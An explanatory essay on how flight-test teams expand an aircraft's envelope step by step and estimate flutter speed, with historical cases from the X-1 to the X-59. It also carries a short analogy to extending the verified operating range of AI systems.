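# Flight-test envelope expansion and its use as a method for extending the operating range of AI systems

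## What a flight envelope is and why it is opened in steps

A flight envelope is the set of speeds, altitudes, loads and configurations (such as flaps or landing gear extended) in which an aircraft can fly or is permitted to fly. Before a new type of aircraft first flies, its designers have only a predicted envelope. In envelope expansion, test crews start in an easy region and work outward a little at a time, until they reach the predicted edge or find a reason to stop short of it. Flight-test methods change slowly. In *A Data-Based Architecture for Flight Test without Test Points*, Harp, Ott and colleagues (2025) complain that in 2024 the US Air Force was still using the experimental methods of 1964.

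Engineers who build AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees have a similar problem. Each guarantee holds in some range of conditions, and eventually somebody wants to use the system outside that range.

### Speed, altitude and load

A flight envelope is usually drawn as a chart with speed along the bottom and altitude up the side. For level flight, the outline looks roughly like an upside-down U. The left edge is the lowest speed at which the wing can hold the aircraft up, the right edge is the highest speed the engines can sustain, and at the top the air is too thin for the aircraft to climb further.

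Two measures of speed matter here, Mach number and dynamic pressure, and they don't always change together. Mach number is speed divided by the local speed of sound. Close to Mach 1, shock waves form on the aircraft and can change where lift acts on it. Dynamic pressure is half the air density times the square of the speed, ½ρV², and it determines how hard the air pushes on the airframe.

NASA's X-59, an experimental jet meant to fly faster than sound without a loud boom, is a current example. Its first fifteen flights went as far as Mach 0.95 at 43,000 feet, according to Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026). On June 12, 2026, it flew at Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, according to Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026). The Mach number rose by almost half, but the air at 55,000 feet is much thinner, so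 the dynamic pressure, calculated with standard-atmosphere values, rose by only about a fifth, to roughly that of a 280-knot flight at sea level. At Mach 1.4 and 20,000 feet, it would be about five times the value at 55,000 feet. A description of where a crew has flown therefore needs the altitude as well as the Mach number.

The other common chart plots speed against load. Load factor is lift divided by weight: 1 g in level flight, more in a turn or a pull-up. Lift depends on dynamic pressure and on the angle of attack, which is the angle between the aircraft's long axis and the oncoming air. As the pilot raises that angle the lift grows, up to the point where the airflow separates from the wing and the lift falls off. That is a stall. Since the lift available before the stall grows with the square of the speed, the highest load factor a pilot can reach at speed V is

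$$n_{\max} = \left(\frac{V}{V_S}\right)^2$$

where V_S is the stalling speed in level flight. Take an aircraft that stalls at 120 knots and has a design limit of 2.5 g. At 150 knots the wing stalls at about 1.6 g, before the pilot can overload anything. At 240 knots the wing could produce 4 g, far more than the designers allowed for. The crossover is at 120 × √2.5, or about 190 knots. The same formula gives the lowest permissible "design maneuvering speed" in the US rules for airliners, eCFR's *§ 25.335 Design airspeeds* (the eCFR is the government's online code of federal regulations).

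Damping is how quickly a vibration dies away after something sets it off. When damping falls to zero, flutter begins, in which the airflow adds energy to the vibration and the structure can break up within seconds.

### Whose limits, and how far apart

People use the word "envelope" for the range predicted in design, the part tested so far, and the limits in an ordinary pilot's handbook. These are three different things, and the gaps between them are deliberate.

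Designers pick a cruising speed and a higher dive speed. Under the eCFR rule, the cruising speed may be at most 0.8 of the dive speed, unless they can justify a smaller gap by calculation. The calculation assumes that something upsets the aircraft at cruising speed, it descends for 20 seconds along a path 7.5 degrees below its original one, and the pilot then pulls out at 1.5 g. The gap must be big enough to cover the speed the aircraft gains, as well as gusts, jet streams, instrument errors and small differences between airframes.

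Suppose the design dive speed is 400 knots. Under the simple version of the rule, the cruising speed can then be at most 320 knots. The maximum operating speed, which is the limit for ordinary pilots, may not be higher than the cruising speed. Under *CS 25.1503 Airspeed limitations*, from the European aviation regulator EASA, pilots may not deliberately exceed this limit in climb, cruise or descent, except in authorised flight tests or pilot training. Test crews go further, to 400 knots if all goes well. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the US flutter rule, they must demonstrate a proper margin of damping at every speed up to that, with no large and rapid drop in damping as they approach it. No one has to fly faster than 400 knots, but the designers must still show that the aircraft would be free of flutter at speeds up to 15 percent higher, or 460 knots.

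The cleared envelope is the part of the predicted envelope that crews have tested and the test organisation has approved so far. Early in a programme it may cover only a small area of the chart. It grows from flight to flight but may never reach the predicted edge.

A margin is the distance kept between permitted conditions and the *estimated* limit. Going slightly past the permitted conditions often has little effect. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, explains that Mach effects come on gradually, so a jet a few hundredths over its Mach limit is still controllable, only a bit less predictable. A wrong estimate of the limit is more dangerous. Gulfstream predicted that its G650 business jet would stall near the ground at an angle of attack of 13.1 degrees and set the stall warning at 12.3. On a 2011 test flight that killed four people, the wing stalled at 11.2 degrees,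 below the warning setting.

### The build-up approach

Working outward in planned increments is called build-up. The US Naval Test Pilot School defines it as "proceeding from the known to the unknown in an incremental, methodical pattern", a definition quoted in a footnote of *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the G650 crash. Testing begins with the best documented and least hazardous conditions and proceeds toward the ones the team wants to reach.

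The X-59's public milestones follow this pattern. The aircraft reached Mach 0.95 before its first supersonic flight on June 5. *Going supersonic! NASA's X-59 jet breaks sound barrier for the 1st time* (Wall, 2026) gives that flight's top speed as about Mach 1.1. The aircraft reached Mach 1.4 a week later, and an image that NASA (2026) published on October 2 shows the cockpit display at Mach 1.53.

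Flight testing is divided into test points, each of which combines one specified condition with one manoeuvre at which the crew takes data. For example, the pilot might hold Mach 0.8 at 30,000 feet in level flight and give the stick one sharp tap. Each test point goes through the same cycle.

1. Predict. Engineers run their model of the aircraft for that exact condition and write down what they expect.
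2. Fly the test point. The pilot sets up the condition and performs the manoeuvre.
3. Measure. Instruments record the loads, motions and vibrations.
4. Compare. Engineers put the measurements beside the prediction and, where the two differ, find out why and correct the model.
5. Decide. The team applies a rule it fixed in advance, and goes on, repeats the point or stops.
6. Move on to the next, slightly more demanding point.

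The wingless HL-10, a research aircraft NASA flew in the 1960s, went through this loop on its first flight. Its pilot found the controls alarmingly sensitive, because he needed only one inch of stick movement between starting to level off at 300 knots and touching down at 200. Flight data confirmed that the control surfaces were more effective than the team had expected. The team changed the gearing between stick and surfaces before the next flight, which fixed the problem. Around 1973, NASA research pilot Milt Thompson described this and other mishaps at the centre in *Problems Encountered in Flight Research*, which NASA published in 2000.

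The cycle is slow. Harp and colleagues describe a major Air Force programme in which crews flew 13,500 manoeuvres to complete 2,199 test points for structures alone, about six tries per point. Engineers discard the data from a manoeuvre flown slightly off its planned speed or altitude, because it no longer matches the prediction. Assuming that every manoeuvre took about the same time, Harp and colleagues estimate that five of the programme's six years went on unusable data. Calling this data unusable is a bit harsh, since a crew that flew a point slightly wrong still learned that the aircraft survived it. But their more basic objection, that each test point checks the model in only one place, seems right. Between points, the team relies on the model and on the hope that nothing changes sharply.

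### Why not just calculate the limits?

Engineers open the envelope in steps because even very good engineers have repeatedly got the calculations wrong. The HL-10 had over 8,000 hours of wind-tunnel testing. One of the models was longer than the aircraft, and the team also tested the real aircraft in a tunnel at NASA's Ames centre. On the first flight, the airflow separated where the tail fins joined the body, and the pilot lost essentially all pitch and roll control. The separation also pushed the nose down, which happened to correct the problem. When the team re-examined the tunnel data closely, they found some slight evidence of the separation.

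The HL-10 had sensitive controls, and the team had two sets of wind-tunnel results for it, one from a 16-inch model and one from the actual aircraft. They reasonably believed the results from the aircraft, but those from the model turned out to be right. Having more data, or more realistic data, was not enough for the engineers to know which prediction to trust.

Thompson gives many other cases. An error in the predicted drag of the XB-70, a very large Mach 3 research aircraft, cut its range by half. Engineers later built a new model to find out why, but still couldn't match the measured drag to better than 10 percent. The X-24B, a later wingless aircraft, had considerably tighter boundaries of controllable flight than predicted. After enough of these errors, his colleagues were no longer surprised when the numbers that describe an aircraft's stability were off by 25 to 30 percent. Before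 a first flight, they would vary each number by 100 or 200 percent in the simulator to see what would happen if it was badly wrong.

All of this is half a century old, and computers now solve the equations of airflow over a whole aircraft. How much this has improved prediction is debatable. The editors of Thompson's paper noted in 2000 that many people saw real improvement in wind-tunnel prediction, but that computed airflow had also missed many problems. In 2011, the predicted stall angle of the G650, a business jet with a conventional shape, was off by almost two degrees.

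Better aerodynamic predictions would not remove the need to open the envelope in steps. On the X-15, the rocket plane that took pilots past Mach 6, the aerodynamic predictions were mostly good, but seals, doors, windows and gearboxes that worked on the ground failed in the heat or the thin air. Nobody had thought to pressurise the gearboxes of the auxiliary power units, for instance, so the lubricating oil boiled off at high altitude.

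### Why not fly straight to the edge?

Even if only flight can settle an aircraft's limits, a team should approach them in steps rather than go to the most demanding condition at once. The X-15 is the best-documented case for this. Once the aircraft had its full-power engine, the team raised its speed roughly half a Mach number at a time toward the design speed of Mach 6, and its altitude 30,000 feet at a time toward 250,000 feet.

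At Mach 3.3, hot air burned the canopy seal. At about Mach 5, the nose-gear door bowed open and let in air that burned through wiring and tubing. The wing's leading edge and the windshield first showed signs of trouble at Mach 5.2. At a slightly higher speed, a small door in the nose opened in flight, and the air burned the tyres off the nose wheels. The engineers dealt with these faults one by one. Thompson argues that if the first flight had gone to Mach 6, all of them would have occurred within seconds of one another, each made worse by the longer exposure, and "we probably would have lost the aircraft".

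That is a participant's judgement about a flight that never happened, but the reasoning is easy to check. In a small step, a fault is mild and usually appears alone, so the engineers can tell what caused it. The pilot can also return to conditions in which the aircraft has already flown safely. A crew that goes straight to the limit loses these advantages, and if the flight succeeds, it has learned about one point and very little about the conditions in between.

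Small steps work only if a problem gives some warning. The crew can see a gradual decline coming but not a collapse between one test point and the next, which is why the flutter rule focuses on sudden drops in damping. Steps also help only with the factors that somebody thought to vary, and a chart of speed and altitude leaves out how fast the pilot reacts. Six research pilots flew the M2-F1, another wingless aircraft, without trouble. The seventh, an experienced test pilot who reacted faster on the controls, set off a growing oscillation immediately after takeoff on two attempts in a row.

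### Verified AI systems and silent extension

A verified AI system, as the term is used here, comes with a checked argument that it will behave safely. The argument has three parts: a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, usually software, which confirms that the system meets the specification in the model. For example, suppose a warehouse vehicle must always be able to stop within 1.5 metres. It drives at 2 metres per second and, on the dry floor in the model, brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it stops in 1 metre. The verifier confirms this for every situation the model describes. If the floor is wet and the braking is halved, the stopping distance becomes 2 metres. The proof is still correct for dry floors, but it covers only the conditions its assumptions describe,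 and those conditions are the system's operating range.

The owner may well want the vehicle to work on wet floors. A deliberate way to extend its range is to write down the new condition, correct the model, test in small steps as a flight-test team would, and then approve or refuse the wider range. If someone instead opens a loading dock on a rainy day and the vehicle drives out, that is silent extension, the use of a system outside its checked range without anyone having decided on it.

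An aircraft can also lose a safety margin gradually, as changes accumulate. The X-15 had two auxiliary power units, and either one should have been able to carry the electrical load if the other failed. Over the years the programme kept adding equipment that needed power. On the 184th flight, as the aircraft climbed through 100,000 feet, one unit shut down, the load switched to the other, and that one shut down as well. The pilot lost his engine and most of his instruments. He restarted one unit and got home with little more than a g-meter and his barometric instruments to go by. Somebody presumably decided to add each piece of equipment, but probably nobody decided to fly without a backup.

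A red line on a gauge shows a pilot the aircraft's speed limit, but the warehouse vehicle can detect a wet floor only if its builders anticipated the hazard and fitted a sensor for it.

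## Choosing and ordering the test points

Before a programme starts, the team writes a test matrix, a table with flight conditions down the side and manoeuvres across the top. The team also sets the order in which the crew will work through the cells. A bad choice of variables or a bad order can waste a lot of careful flying.

### What to vary and what to hold fixed

A flight condition involves more than speed and altitude. Flight Test & Safety Consultants' *Flight Readiness Review (FRR)* (2012) is a checklist for the meeting at which a board decides whether an aircraft is ready for testing. For the envelope expansion plan, it lists the build-up strategy and the limits on centre of gravity, weight, airspeed, altitude, fuel and number of crew. Five of these variables at five settings each make 3,125 combinations, and engineers want several manoeuvres at each one. By comparison, the six-year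 Air Force programme that Harp and colleagues describe completed 2,199 structural test points.

Teams therefore hold most variables fixed while they raise one or two. The X-59's pilots left the landing gear down for the first four flights, and AIN (2026) reported a plan to retract it for the first time on the fifth. Pilots repeat much the same manoeuvres at each condition so that engineers can compare the results. According to NASA, the X-59's manoeuvres include a "rollercoaster", in which the pilot pitches the aircraft up and down; a "bank-to-bank", a gentle roll to one side and then through level to the other; and a flutter excitation, which deliberately makes the structure vibrate.

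Variables that a team means to hold fixed can still change. The X-59 team slightly adjusted the control software at various points in the testing (NASA, 2026). Points flown before such a change were, strictly, flown on a slightly different aircraft, and someone has to decide which of them to repeat. NASA also plans to make the sonic boom quieter by repositioning fuel on board (Aerospace America), which shifts the centre of gravity. Such changes are presumably why the readiness checklist puts configuration records under the same heading as the build-up strategy.

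The team must also work out in which direction each variable becomes more dangerous. Hashii and Thompson's *Best Practices for Training the Structures Flight Test Engineer* lists high speeds, high load factors and, perhaps surprisingly to a newcomer, low altitudes as the edges of the envelope where structural testing is riskiest. A crew therefore reaches a new Mach number at high altitude first, where the thinner air puts less load on the structure, and repeats it at lower altitudes later.

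### How large a step to take

A given increase in indicated airspeed adds more dynamic pressure at high speed than at low speed. For the aircraft in the previous section, which has a dive speed of 400 knots, going from 200 to 220 knots adds about 5 percent of the dynamic pressure at 400 knots, while going from 380 to 400 adds about 10 percent. Just to keep the pressure increments constant, the team has to cut its 20-knot steps to about 11 knots near the top.

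The predicted limit may also be wrong. Suppose a team predicts trouble at 400 knots and never covers more than half the remaining distance in one step. From 300 knots it goes to 350, then 375, then about 388. If trouble actually begins at 380, the third step still goes past it. Smaller steps help only if the engineers measure something that worsens as the aircraft approaches the real limit, such as damping. Each extra point then gives them another measurement of the trend while they can still stop.

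Steps can also be too small. If the expected change is smaller than the measurement error, the crew uses up a flight and learns almost nothing. Smaller steps also mean more points and therefore more repeats. Hashii and Thompson warn that too many repeats tire and frustrate the pilot, making him more likely to overload the aircraft by accident.

Teams also add pauses near the limit. Hashii and Thompson suggest that the whole group stop for a discussion between the tests at 80 percent of the design load and those at 100 percent. On an aircraft designed for 2.5 g, the pause falls between 2 g and 2.5 g. For fast programmes, they recommend fixed break points at which the engineers must finish their analysis before flights continue. A team can easily fall behind when flights are close together. NASA reported that the X-59 flew six times in one week around the end of September 2026.

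Hashii and Thompson plotted 26 serious test accidents since 1960 by flight number and concluded that a first flight is not significantly riskier than later ones. None of the accidents involving structural failure happened in the first 40 flights. The sample is small, and the plot shows the number of accidents rather than the rate per flight, but the pattern fits their observation that first flights stay inside a small envelope with plenty of structural margin. They complain that engineers who join later, when the margins are thinner, often get far less training than the first-flight team did.

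### The Bell X-1, 1947

The US Air Force used the Bell X-1, a small rocket aircraft dropped from a bomber, to find out whether a piloted aircraft could pass Mach 1 under control. Captain Chuck Yeager reached Mach 0.85 on his first powered flight, on August 29, 1947. He then reached Mach 0.89, 0.91 and, by September 12, 0.92, followed by 0.925 on October 8. The steps shrank from Mach 0.04 to 0.005 as he approached the speeds that worried people.

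In that region, the pilot could barely raise or lower the nose with the elevator, the hinged rear part of the horizontal tail. At an indicated Mach 0.94, Yeager pulled back on the control column and the aircraft hardly responded. A shock wave had formed on the tail near the hinge, and the elevator was moving in the disturbed air behind it.

Yeager could slow down and regain control, so the team had time to look for another way to fly the aircraft. Bell had built the X-1 so that the pilot could trim it by changing the angle of the whole horizontal tail in flight. On October 14, Yeager tried using this for control at about Mach 0.83, 0.88 and 0.92, moving the tail a fraction of a degree at a time, and it worked at each speed. He went on to Mach 1.06 at about 43,000 feet, becoming the first pilot to fly faster than sound in level flight.

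The steps were less even than they looked from the cockpit, though. On October 10, four days before the first supersonic flight, Yeager's Mach meter showed about 0.94, but when engineers corrected the recorded data, they got about 0.997. Shock waves near Mach 1 disturb the air pressure that a Mach meter depends on, so the instrument was least accurate where the team was taking its smallest steps.

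### The Bell X-2, 1956

The X-2 was a swept-wing rocket aircraft that the Air Force wanted to take to Mach 3. On July 23, 1956, Lieutenant Colonel Frank Everest flew it to Mach 2.87. He reported that the controls were only marginally effective at such speeds. Wind-tunnel tests, simulator work and data from his flights suggested severe stability problems near Mach 3.

On September 27, on his first flight in the X-2, Captain Milburn Apt reached almost Mach 3.2, faster than anyone before him. His briefing had warned him against abrupt control movements above about Mach 2.7. Soon after the engine stopped, while still close to Mach 3, he began to turn back toward the base. The aircraft rolled and tumbled out of control. Apt separated the escape capsule from the aircraft but did not get out before it hit the ground, and he died in the impact. Nobody knows why he turned so early. His instruments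 may have lagged and shown too low a speed, or he may have feared ending up too far from the lakebed where he had to land.

Apt flew the X-2 straight at his top speed without losing control, and lost control only when he turned. The aircraft's tendency to keep its nose pointing forward weakened as the Mach number rose, and weakened further as the angle of attack rose, and a turn needs a higher angle of attack. In an aircraft with most of its mass spread along a thin fuselage, a roll can then swing the nose sideways and up or down, which engineers call inertia coupling. Everest had turned at lower speeds, but nobody had turned at Apt's speed, and Apt was new to the aircraft. People often blame the size of the step in speed. It was bold given the predictions, but it was only about a third of a Mach number, or 11 percent, and the X-15 later survived steps of about half a Mach number.

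### Jespersen's objection to "low to high"

On the X-1 and X-2, more speed did mean more danger. In *Deconstructing Myths about the Build-up Approach*, Jespersen (2021), a US Navy test pilot and instructor, argues that test plans apply this idea too widely. He disputes each part of a sample test-plan statement, under which crews go from low to high load factor, small to large control inputs, low to high excess power, low to high airspeed, and slow to fast control movements. For each part, he describes a case in one of two training aircraft, the propeller-driven T-6B or the twin-jet T-38C, in which the supposedly gentle end is the awkward one.

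Jespersen would start testing full 360-degree rolls in the T-6B with larger sideways stick movements, although a small one might seem more cautious, because the pilot can better predict the attitude in which the aircraft will finish. The T-6B rolls slowly at low and medium speeds, and a small input makes the roll last longer. While the aircraft is upside down, its nose drops toward the ground. At 60 degrees per second, for example, it is more or less inverted for three seconds, compared with nine seconds at 20 degrees per second. Jespersen writes that the small input leaves the T-6B in a steep dive at the end of the roll.

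In the T-6B, a test point at a low load factor can be harder to fly than one at a higher load factor. In a wind-up turn, the pilot gradually tightens the turn to raise the load factor. The aircraft has a lot of excess power at low altitude, so at full power and low g the pilot may have to point the nose steeply upward to stop it from speeding up. He can soon end up outside the data tolerances or in an attitude he didn't intend. At higher g, the test point may be a simple level turn.

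The T-38C has the reverse problem at high altitude. Its specific excess power is very low there. This quantity is

$$P_s = \frac{V(T - D)}{W}$$

where V is speed, T thrust, D drag and W weight, and it gives the rate at which the aircraft could climb without slowing down. A tight turn adds drag and makes it negative, so the pilot can hold his speed only by giving up height. To fly a high-g turn at high speed he has to overbank and pull almost vertically down through the test altitudes, and he may go supersonic by accident as he ends the point. A plan that puts low excess power first sends him there early.

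At low speed and high altitude, the T-38C's engines are also prone to flameout and to compressor stall, a breakdown of the airflow inside the engine, so the pilot must move the throttles carefully. The risk continues after the test point, when an ordinary throttle movement on the way to the next one may make an engine flame out. Jespersen would start with the higher speeds, where the pilot can use the throttles freely.

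Jespersen's last example is about the pilot's habits. The T-38C is sluggish in pitch when slow and extremely sensitive when fast. A pilot who starts with the slow points learns to make big, quick stick movements to point the nose. If he carries that habit into the faster points, Jespersen expects him to overstress the aircraft. A pilot who starts fast learns to move the stick gently and can make larger movements as the speed comes down.

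Jespersen concludes from these cases that teams should consider not only a test point's distance from the edge of the envelope, the usual criterion, but also how hard it is to fly and what attitude and condition it leaves the aircraft in. Most of the hazards he describes arise while the pilot is setting up a point or leaving it, and a test matrix lists only the points themselves.

Jespersen's argument is only a limited challenge to ordinary build-up. He picked two aircraft whose handling was already well known, so he could say which end of the envelope was awkward. A team with a new aircraft often can't, and starting fast to train a light touch would be a poor idea if nobody yet knows where flutter begins. He also gives no accident figures, and he still wants teams to consider the envelope first. His examples do show that a build-up statement copied from one test plan to the next can lead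 a crew to fly a harder point before an easier one. Pilots can use a simulator to find out which points are awkward to enter or leave before the team settles the order.

He also wants the team to revisit the order as it learns, even after a board has signed the plan. On the X-1, the discovery about the elevator changed what Yeager had to test next, and no one could have included that change in the August plan.

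### The X-59, 2025 and 2026

NASA's current X-59 programme began with the standard gradual build-up. The aircraft first flew on October 28, 2025, at 230 mph and 12,000 feet. For the second flight, after months of maintenance, NASA planned to repeat that condition to check that the aircraft still behaved as before, and then go to 260 mph at 20,000 feet. Test pilot Jim Less told NASA that the approach was to increase speed and altitude in "small, measured chunks".

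The steps soon got bigger. The aircraft reached 32,000 feet on April 7, 2026, then 43,000 feet and speeds of Mach 0.8 to 0.95 on April 10 and 14, in its eighth and ninth flights (NASA, 2026). The team then tested lower and slower conditions before a review in late May. Project manager Cathy Bahm told NASA that the priority had been to get high and fast early to investigate "the higher-risk portion of the envelope". Crews could then fly the lower and slower points while the engineers worked through what they had found.

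This is a sensible use of time, since the difficult data take longest to analyse. It also means that the crew met the riskier conditions with less experience of the aircraft than a strict low-to-high order would have given them. Which points are "lower-risk" also depends on the kind of risk. Slow flight puts less stress on the structure, but the X-59 is strongly unstable in pitch below the speed of sound. With the controls frozen, a small disturbance would double in about 0.22 seconds, so the flight computers have to make constant corrections.

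The step from Mach 1.1 on June 5 to Mach 1.4 a week later may have been less alarming than it looks. The aircraft climbed no higher than 43,400 feet on June 5, according to NASA (2026). If it reached its top speed at that height, the dynamic pressure was about 7 percent lower on the Mach 1.4 flight, assuming a standard atmosphere.

After that the crews tested intermediate points. The 25th flight, on August 21, went to Mach 1.2 and about 49,000 feet, well inside the earlier maximum. *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by late October the aircraft had made 41 flights and reached Mach 1.53 and a little over 56,000 feet. NASA (2026) had planned to reach the aircraft's maximum speed and altitude, Mach 1.6 and 60,000 feet, in the block of flights that began in June. The totals published by late November did not show the aircraft reaching either figure, and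 NASA was still expanding the envelope.

### Why no single order exists

Even if increasing any variable always increased the danger, a team could not rank all its test points by risk. Mach 0.9 at 3 g would be riskier than Mach 0.8 at 2 g, but Mach 0.8 at 3 g and Mach 0.9 at 2 g can't be ranked this way because each is higher in one variable and lower in the other. Mathematicians call an ordering that may leave some pairs unranked a partial order. If each point must come after every other point that is no faster and no more heavily loaded, three speeds and three load factors still allow 42 different sequences of the nine points, and the rule gives no reason to prefer any of them.

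In practice the variables interact, so how low a speed is safe depends on the load factor. The aircraft from the previous section stalls at 120 knots in level flight, but in a 2 g turn it stalls at 120 × √2, or about 170 knots. It can therefore fly straight at 150 knots but can't sustain that turn at the same speed. Close to 400 knots, the concern is flutter. The safest speed is somewhere in between and changes with the load factor.

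Which flights are riskiest also depends on the hazard. Hashii and Thompson call the first flight generally the least risky for structures but arguably the riskiest for the electrical, hydraulic and flight-control systems. A single "risk" column in the test matrix would have to average these ratings somehow, and the average would be of little use to either the structures engineers or the systems engineers.

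Test teams commonly change one variable at a time. This makes faults easier to trace, but it can miss dangerous combinations like the one that killed Apt. A team interested in turns at Mach 3 has to increase both speed and angle of attack gradually, and include test points that combine the two increases.

Recording which points depend on which others is more practical than ranking them all. The readiness checklist from Flight Test & Safety Consultants requires the team to identify "progressive testing and test dependencies" in full. For the X-2, one dependency might have ruled out turning at a given Mach number until a crew had flown straight at that speed and turned at a slightly lower one. The team can then choose among the permitted next points by how hard they are to fly, how they end, or how long the data will take to analyse, and can choose again after each flight. Some algorithms calculate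 this choice from the measurements so far.

A dependency protects a pilot only if he can tell which condition he is in. Apt's briefing already contained a warning tied to Mach 2.7, and if his instruments lagged, he may have believed he was obeying it.

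## Estimating how far away flutter is

A team can shorten its steps near a limit only if it has some idea where the limit is. For flutter, engineers mostly estimate the limit by measuring damping at each test point, fitting a curve and finding the speed at which the curve reaches zero. This works well on some aircraft, but on others the damping hardly changes until the aircraft is close to flutter, so a curve through the earlier points gives a badly wrong estimate.

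### How two vibrations feed each other

A wing can vibrate in several patterns, called modes, each with its own natural frequency. In the simplest bending mode, the wingtip moves up and down. In the simplest torsion mode, the wing twists, so its leading edge rises and falls.

In flight, the air normally damps the bending. As the wing moves down, the air meets it from slightly below, which raises the angle of attack, and the extra lift resists the motion. Twisting also changes the lift, but as long as the wing twists at a higher frequency than it bends, this change pushes with the bending motion about as often as against it, so the effects roughly cancel.

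The air forces also act like an extra spring on the wing, so the frequencies shift as the speed rises. In classic flutter, the bending and torsion frequencies move toward each other until the two motions combine into a single vibration. The wing can then twist leading edge up as it rises and leading edge down as it sinks. When it does, lift pushes the wing in the direction it is moving, so the vibration draws energy from the airflow on every cycle. At the flutter speed, this energy equals what the damping removes, and above that speed each swing is larger than the last.

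Movements of other parts of an aircraft can combine in the same way. The first recorded case, on a Handley Page O/400 bomber in 1916, combined twisting of the fuselage with the left and right elevators swinging in opposite directions. A tube joining the two elevators stopped the flutter. Speed alone is a poor guide to which aircraft are at risk, since home-built aircraft have fluttered at 55 mph.

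### Shaking the aircraft on purpose

Before formal flutter tests existed, crews flew a new aircraft to its maximum speed to see whether it held together. The NASA report *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) dates the first formal test to 1935, when von Schlippe in Germany used a rotating off-centre weight to shake an aircraft at its natural frequencies. He raised the speed in stages and plotted the size of the vibration at each one. Damping falls as an aircraft approaches flutter, so the same shaking produces a larger vibration and the curve climbs steeply. An engineer can therefore estimate the flutter speed from flights at lower speeds.

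German teams used the method successfully until 1938, when a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed during tests. According to Kehoe, the probable causes were inadequate shaking and poor measuring and recording equipment. American engineers took up the method in the 1940s. Their November 1941 plot for a Cessna AT-8 shows that the aircraft escaped destructive flutter "by the narrowest of margins".

Weak excitation can hide flutter. In one test in the 1950s, a pilot excited the tail fin with sharp rudder movements, but this caused no flutter. Small rockets on the aircraft then set off flutter at a speed 5 knots lower. In 1986 a Transavia PL12/T-400 light aircraft passed a flutter test that relied on control movements and natural turbulence for excitation. On a later flight in rough weather, its rudder and tail boom oscillated violently.

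Test teams have tried many ways to shake an aircraft, and each has drawbacks. Sharp control movements need no extra equipment but excite little vibration above about 10 cycles per second. Moving weights and small wingtip vanes give better control of the frequency, but their mass can alter the vibrations. Turbulence also needs no extra equipment, but it is often too weak. On an F-16XL, a modified F-16 fighter, light to moderate turbulence excited only one mode well, while a vane excited all of them. The turbulence data also gave consistently lower damping values. Underestimating damping errs on the safe side, but weak excitation also scatters the values, which makes a real decline harder to see.

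Accelerometers and strain gauges record the response. In the simplest analysis, the exciter stops abruptly and the engineers watch the vibration die away. If one peak has height x₁ and the next has height x₂, the damping is approximately

$$\zeta \approx \frac{1}{2\pi}\ln\frac{x_1}{x_2}$$

Engineers often give damping as a percentage of critical damping, the amount at which a disturbed structure would return to rest without oscillating. At 5 percent, each peak of the vibration is about 73 percent as high as the one before. At 0.4 percent, each peak is more than 97 percent as high, and the vibration takes nearly 30 cycles to halve.

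Early flutter engineers sometimes did this by hand aboard the aircraft. Radio links later let them stay on the ground, and from the 1970s computers gave them damping values soon after each test point. The work is still slow. The F-14 fighter needed 489 frequency sweeps to clear its basic envelope. Kehoe considers the acceleration from one test point to the next the most critical part, because the engineers then have no damping values and must rely on their experience and the moving sensor traces.

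### Extrapolating the damping

Damping extrapolation is the most common prediction method. A typical version fits a quadratic in the airspeed V,

$$\zeta(V) = a_0 + a_1V + a_2V^2$$

and takes the speed at which it reaches zero as the flutter speed. The fit needs at least three test points.

Here is an invented example. A team measures damping of 5.0 percent at 300 knots, 4.6 percent at 340 and 3.8 percent at 380. After the first two points, it can only draw a straight line, which falls by 0.01 percentage points per knot and reaches zero at 800 knots. With the third point it can fit the quadratic

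$$\zeta(V) = 5.0 - 0.005(V-300) - 0.000125(V-300)^2$$

which reaches zero at about 481 knots. One more measurement, only 40 knots further on, has taken more than 300 knots off the estimate, even though 3.8 percent is not a low value in itself.

The team must also leave the 15 percent margin that the US flutter rule requires. *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024), the current guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, adds this margin to the design dive speed rather than subtracting it from the flutter speed. The team therefore divides the flutter speed by 1.15 to find the highest permissible dive speed. (In the mid-1940s, the US factor was 1.2.) A flutter speed of 481 knots gives a limit of about 418 knots, whereas mistakenly subtracting 15 percent would give 409. The straight line through the first two points would have allowed a dive speed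 of almost 700 knots, far above the flutter speed estimated from the quadratic.

Part of the margin has to cover changes to the aircraft after the tests. The FAA tells designers to consider paint, repairs, worn joints, and water or ice on the control surfaces. Conference slides from EASA (2026) mention drain holes that stop water from collecting and a replacement rudder trim spring to prevent flutter of the horizontal tail.

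Measurement error can also erase a 15 percent margin. If the third reading in the example had been 4.0 percent, the quadratic would put flutter at 529 knots. If it had been 3.6 percent, the estimate would be 457 knots. If instead the middle reading had been 4.3 percent rather than 4.6, the fitted curve would level off at 3.4 percent and then rise, so the equation would have no real solution and the calculation would give no flutter speed.

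The FAA sets no minimum damping for flight tests. It asks teams to look for a clear trend of damping against speed. If they can't find one, they have to fly enough points to be reasonably confident that damping isn't getting worse. This is sensible, but it leaves a lot to judgement. A flat trend can mean that flutter is far away or that damping hasn't started to fall yet.

Kehoe gives two cases in which engineers could see flutter approaching from the trend in damping. On a KC-135 tanker with experimental winglets, modes at 2.6 and 3.0 cycles per second coupled as the speed rose. The damping fell gradually, and the team stopped in time. On an F-16 with a particular load of missiles, bombs and fuel tanks, a straight-line extrapolation closely matched the speed at which the damping actually reached zero. The team could check this safely because, with that load, the vibration grows only to a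 limited size (a limit-cycle oscillation). Kehoe doubted that the same techniques would catch a sudden drop in damping between two test points.

### Using the frequencies as well

Zimmerman and Weissenburger proposed a different quantity in 1964, the flutter margin. It combines the damping of two modes with their frequencies, which are usually easier to measure. Write β₁ and β₂ for the rates at which the two vibrations grow (negative while they are dying away) and ω₁ and ω₂ for their frequencies in radians per second. The flutter margin is then

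$$F=\left[\frac{\omega_2^2-\omega_1^2}{2}+\frac{\beta_2^2-\beta_1^2}{2}\right]^2+4\beta_1\beta_2\left[\frac{\omega_2^2+\omega_1^2}{2}+2\left(\frac{\beta_2+\beta_1}{2}\right)^2\right]-\left[\frac{\beta_2-\beta_1}{\beta_2+\beta_1}\cdot\frac{\omega_2^2-\omega_1^2}{2}+2\left(\frac{\beta_2+\beta_1}{2}\right)^2\right]^2$$

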